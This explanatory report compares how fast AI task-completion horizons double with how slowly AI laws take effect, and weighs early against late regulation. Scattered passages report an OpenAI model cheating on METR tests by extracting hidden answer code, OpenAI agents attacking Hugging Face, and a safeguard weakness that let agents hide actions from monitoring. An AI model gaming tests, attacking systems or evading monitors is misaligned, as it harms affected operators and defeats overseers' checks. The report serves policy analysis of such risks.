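Estimates of how fast the horizon doubles differ by a factor of more than two. The original estimate was about seven months, for models released between 2019 and early 2025. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and got 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days, or about three months, for the period since 2024. In November, its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure again in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that the relevant capabilities were getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal,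 2026) puts the latest doubling time at roughly 3.6 months and Astra's horizon at about a work week.

The long-run average is between these rates. METR put the horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 3.5 minutes. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon grew almost 700-fold in the 42 months before Astra's release. That is 9.4 doublings, or one every four and a half months. The comparison is approximate because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

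The tasks also limit how high the measure can go. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less (METR 2026, February progress report). Before the November update, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* described values above 16 hours as unreliable. The update added tasks that would probably take people far longer, so 40 hours is now within the measure's range. But the human times for very long tasks are partly estimates, because few people can be paid to spend weeks on a test.

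### Each delay in doublings

The number of doublings during a delay is the length of the delay divided by the doubling time. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, a 12-month delay spans 3.3 doublings and the horizon grows tenfold. If the doubling time is seven months, the same delay spans 1.7 doublings and the horizon grows a little over threefold.

| Delay | Months | Doublings, at 3.6 months each | Doublings, at 7 months each |
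|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to EU duties for model makers | 32 | 8.9 | 4.6 |
| ChatGPT to EU power to fine them | 44 | 12.2 | 6.3 |
| ChatGPT to New York's law | 49 | 13.6 | 7.0 |
| ChatGPT to EU rules for high-risk uses | 60 | 16.7 | 8.6 |
| ChatGPT to Illinois's audits | 61 or more | 16.9 or more | 8.7 or more |
| ChatGPT to EU rules for high-risk products | 68 | 18.9 | 9.7 |
| Astra's release to limits on its cyber use | 0 | 0 | 0 |
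| Anthropic's first break-in to disclosure | 3 to 4 | About 1 | About 0.5 |
| July attack to OpenAI identifying its agents | 0.3 | 0.1 | Under 0.1 |
| July attack to OpenAI announcing a pause | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The rows for future dates assume that the trend continues. The faster rate is probably too fast for the delays that began in 2022, because it comes from recent models. At the long-run average of one doubling about every four and a half months, the horizon doubled ten times, or grew about a thousandfold, between the release of ChatGPT and the date the EU gained its power to fine model makers.

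Companies responded within a fraction of a doubling, while laws took several doublings. The comparison is uneven, because a company can change its own settings without consulting anyone, while a law has to bind companies that would rather not comply. Still, it suggests that more frequent duties can keep up better. At the faster rate, the horizon could grow tenfold between the yearly reviews of a safety framework that New York requires, but less than twofold between the quarterly summaries of internal risks.

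### Problems with counting in doublings

Doublings of the time horizon don't all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a tenfold increase. Some of the early doublings in the table may represent very little progress.

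When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested the same way. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such attempts as failures. A model that gets around a test's rules is a safety concern whatever its horizon.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons for real work are far shorter than tests suggest and grow more slowly, and that test tasks are too tidy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports his claim that the horizons are shorter. The estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on real research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to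 35 percent. The October figures imply a 50 percent horizon of a little over two hours, compared with about 40 hours for Astra in METR's tests.

The growth rate is harder to settle. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's four percentages suggests that the 50 percent horizon grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months, doubling every five months, while the 80 percent horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because they use only two data points for each month, and the 80 percent values are far below the range that OpenAI reported. They would explain why both sides can find support, since AI may be improving quickly at tasks it sometimes completes but becoming reliable only slowly.

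METR found a similar division between kinds of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems kept improving at work that a computer can check, but that METR's staff found none of the systems' designs for new AI tests useful. A time horizon also does not measure danger or use. An agent with a two-hour horizon and access to a real network may do more harm than one with a 40-hour horizon and no access.

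### The case against early rules

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson and argue that rules written before a harm occurs may target the wrong hazard. They object most to restrictions that respond to anticipated harms, fall on companies instead of the people who misuse their products, and bypass normal lawmaking. The American government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later undid those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

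Kapoor and Narayanan also think that trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands would delay access by only a few months. A country needs enriched uranium to build a nuclear weapon, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To keep restricting access, a government would need ever stricter controls on releases and research. They would rather put the effort into resilience, such as finding flaws in hospitals' computers and checking orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work whether or not an attacker uses AI.

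The EU's experience partly supports them. The Commission's 2021 proposal focused on how people would use AI systems, and lawmakers later had to add rules for general-purpose models. Hazards are hard to predict, which is also why *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, an American think tank that usually favours markets, prefers a duty to disclose. It presents mandatory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

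New York, by contrast, addressed the risks of using AI models internally before a well-known accident involved such use. Its governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, about three and a half months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The act makes large developers assess the risks of internal use, which is where the attack began. Whether the attack would count as a catastrophic risk depends on the law's definition.

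### The case against waiting

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues argue for acting under uncertainty in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report for RAND, a research organisation that advises governments. Language models drafted the report under the researchers' direction. It compares advanced AI with an attack that defence planners consider unlikely but prepare for without first agreeing on the odds. It argues that governments should likewise decide in advance which events would make them act, and suggests acting when AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself. It also warns that yearly assessments may be too slow.

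That trigger could be close. From a horizon of one work week in September 2026, AI would reach four weeks after two doublings, around April 2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and around November 2027 if it doubles every seven months. Both dates are before the EU's high-risk rules begin. But if Naam is right about real work, the trigger is much further away than METR's tests suggest.

The danger of waiting to act depends on how severe the harm could be. The July attack prompted pauses within weeks, and companies could repair the affected systems. Developers can learn from incidents like that, but not from a disaster that killed a very large number of people. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance of such a disaster within six months.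 The magazine calls such early dates an outlier even among people who worry about AI.

Waiting to introduce protections also does more harm when adoption is fast, because more people are exposed before the protections arrive, as in the model of unprotected use. Kapoor and Narayanan's account of slow adoption offers little reassurance, because they acknowledge that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without first reorganising a company.

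A delay of a few months is also more valuable than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. Brotli's developers only needed to publish a fix they had already written. If defenders can use an advanced model to find such flaws before attackers get it, a short head start could prevent real damage. Kapoor and Narayanan accept mild versions of this, such as testing models before release to give defenders time.

Early rules are therefore easiest to justify when they impose duties that do little harm if the predicted hazard never appears, such as reporting incidents and letting outsiders inspect safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan say that people on both sides already support transparency and audits. Lawmakers can also undo these duties more easily than a ban, which answers part of Collingridge's dilemma. Detailed rules about particular uses are harder to justify early, as the EU's missing standards show. But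 disclosure alone doesn't stop an agent from leaving its test environment, so someone with the power to act on the reports has to read them.

### Published policy and tested practice

A safety policy describes what a company intends to do, but somebody has to test the safeguards to find out whether the company does it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's safeguards in a pilot review in 2026. On 22 October they announced several new weaknesses in the company's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

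Most outside evaluations have a narrower purpose. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days to test it on five tasks, and said it had not tried to verify whether Anthropic was complying with its own policy. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what METR published. A reader who sees that METR evaluated a model could easily assume it checked more than it did.

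Four METR researchers later had longer access, spending 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded in November that AI development there was going about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI itself. The earlier estimate, published with Opus 5.5, was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, another post by Mowshowitz, gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read the report, thought Anthropic had already crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

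Outsiders cannot check that reading, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material could help competitors speed up their research. That reason is plausible, but without the evidence, readers have to trust either the company or the evaluators it let in. Mother Jones points out that evaluators' access still depends on company policy, and that they are far less independent than bank examiners. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI has also announced some form of embedded evaluators.

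OpenAI reports that the weeks of work its researchers recorded on safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, with faster growth after the July incident. The increase shows that the company moved people to the problem, but not whether its agents are now less likely to escape.

Some of the new laws apply more directly to companies' safety practices. Under the EU's ban on non-consensual sexual images, the maker of a general image tool can break the law if such images are a foreseeable result and its safeguards do not reliably prevent them. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) suggests that a company relying only on its terms of use would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate.

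From January 2027, New York law will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and a new state-backed research centre will help officials review them. Illinois law goes further by requiring independent audits, starting in 2028, of whether developers comply. Until then, anyone who wants to test a developer's safeguards from the inside will usually need the developer's permission.
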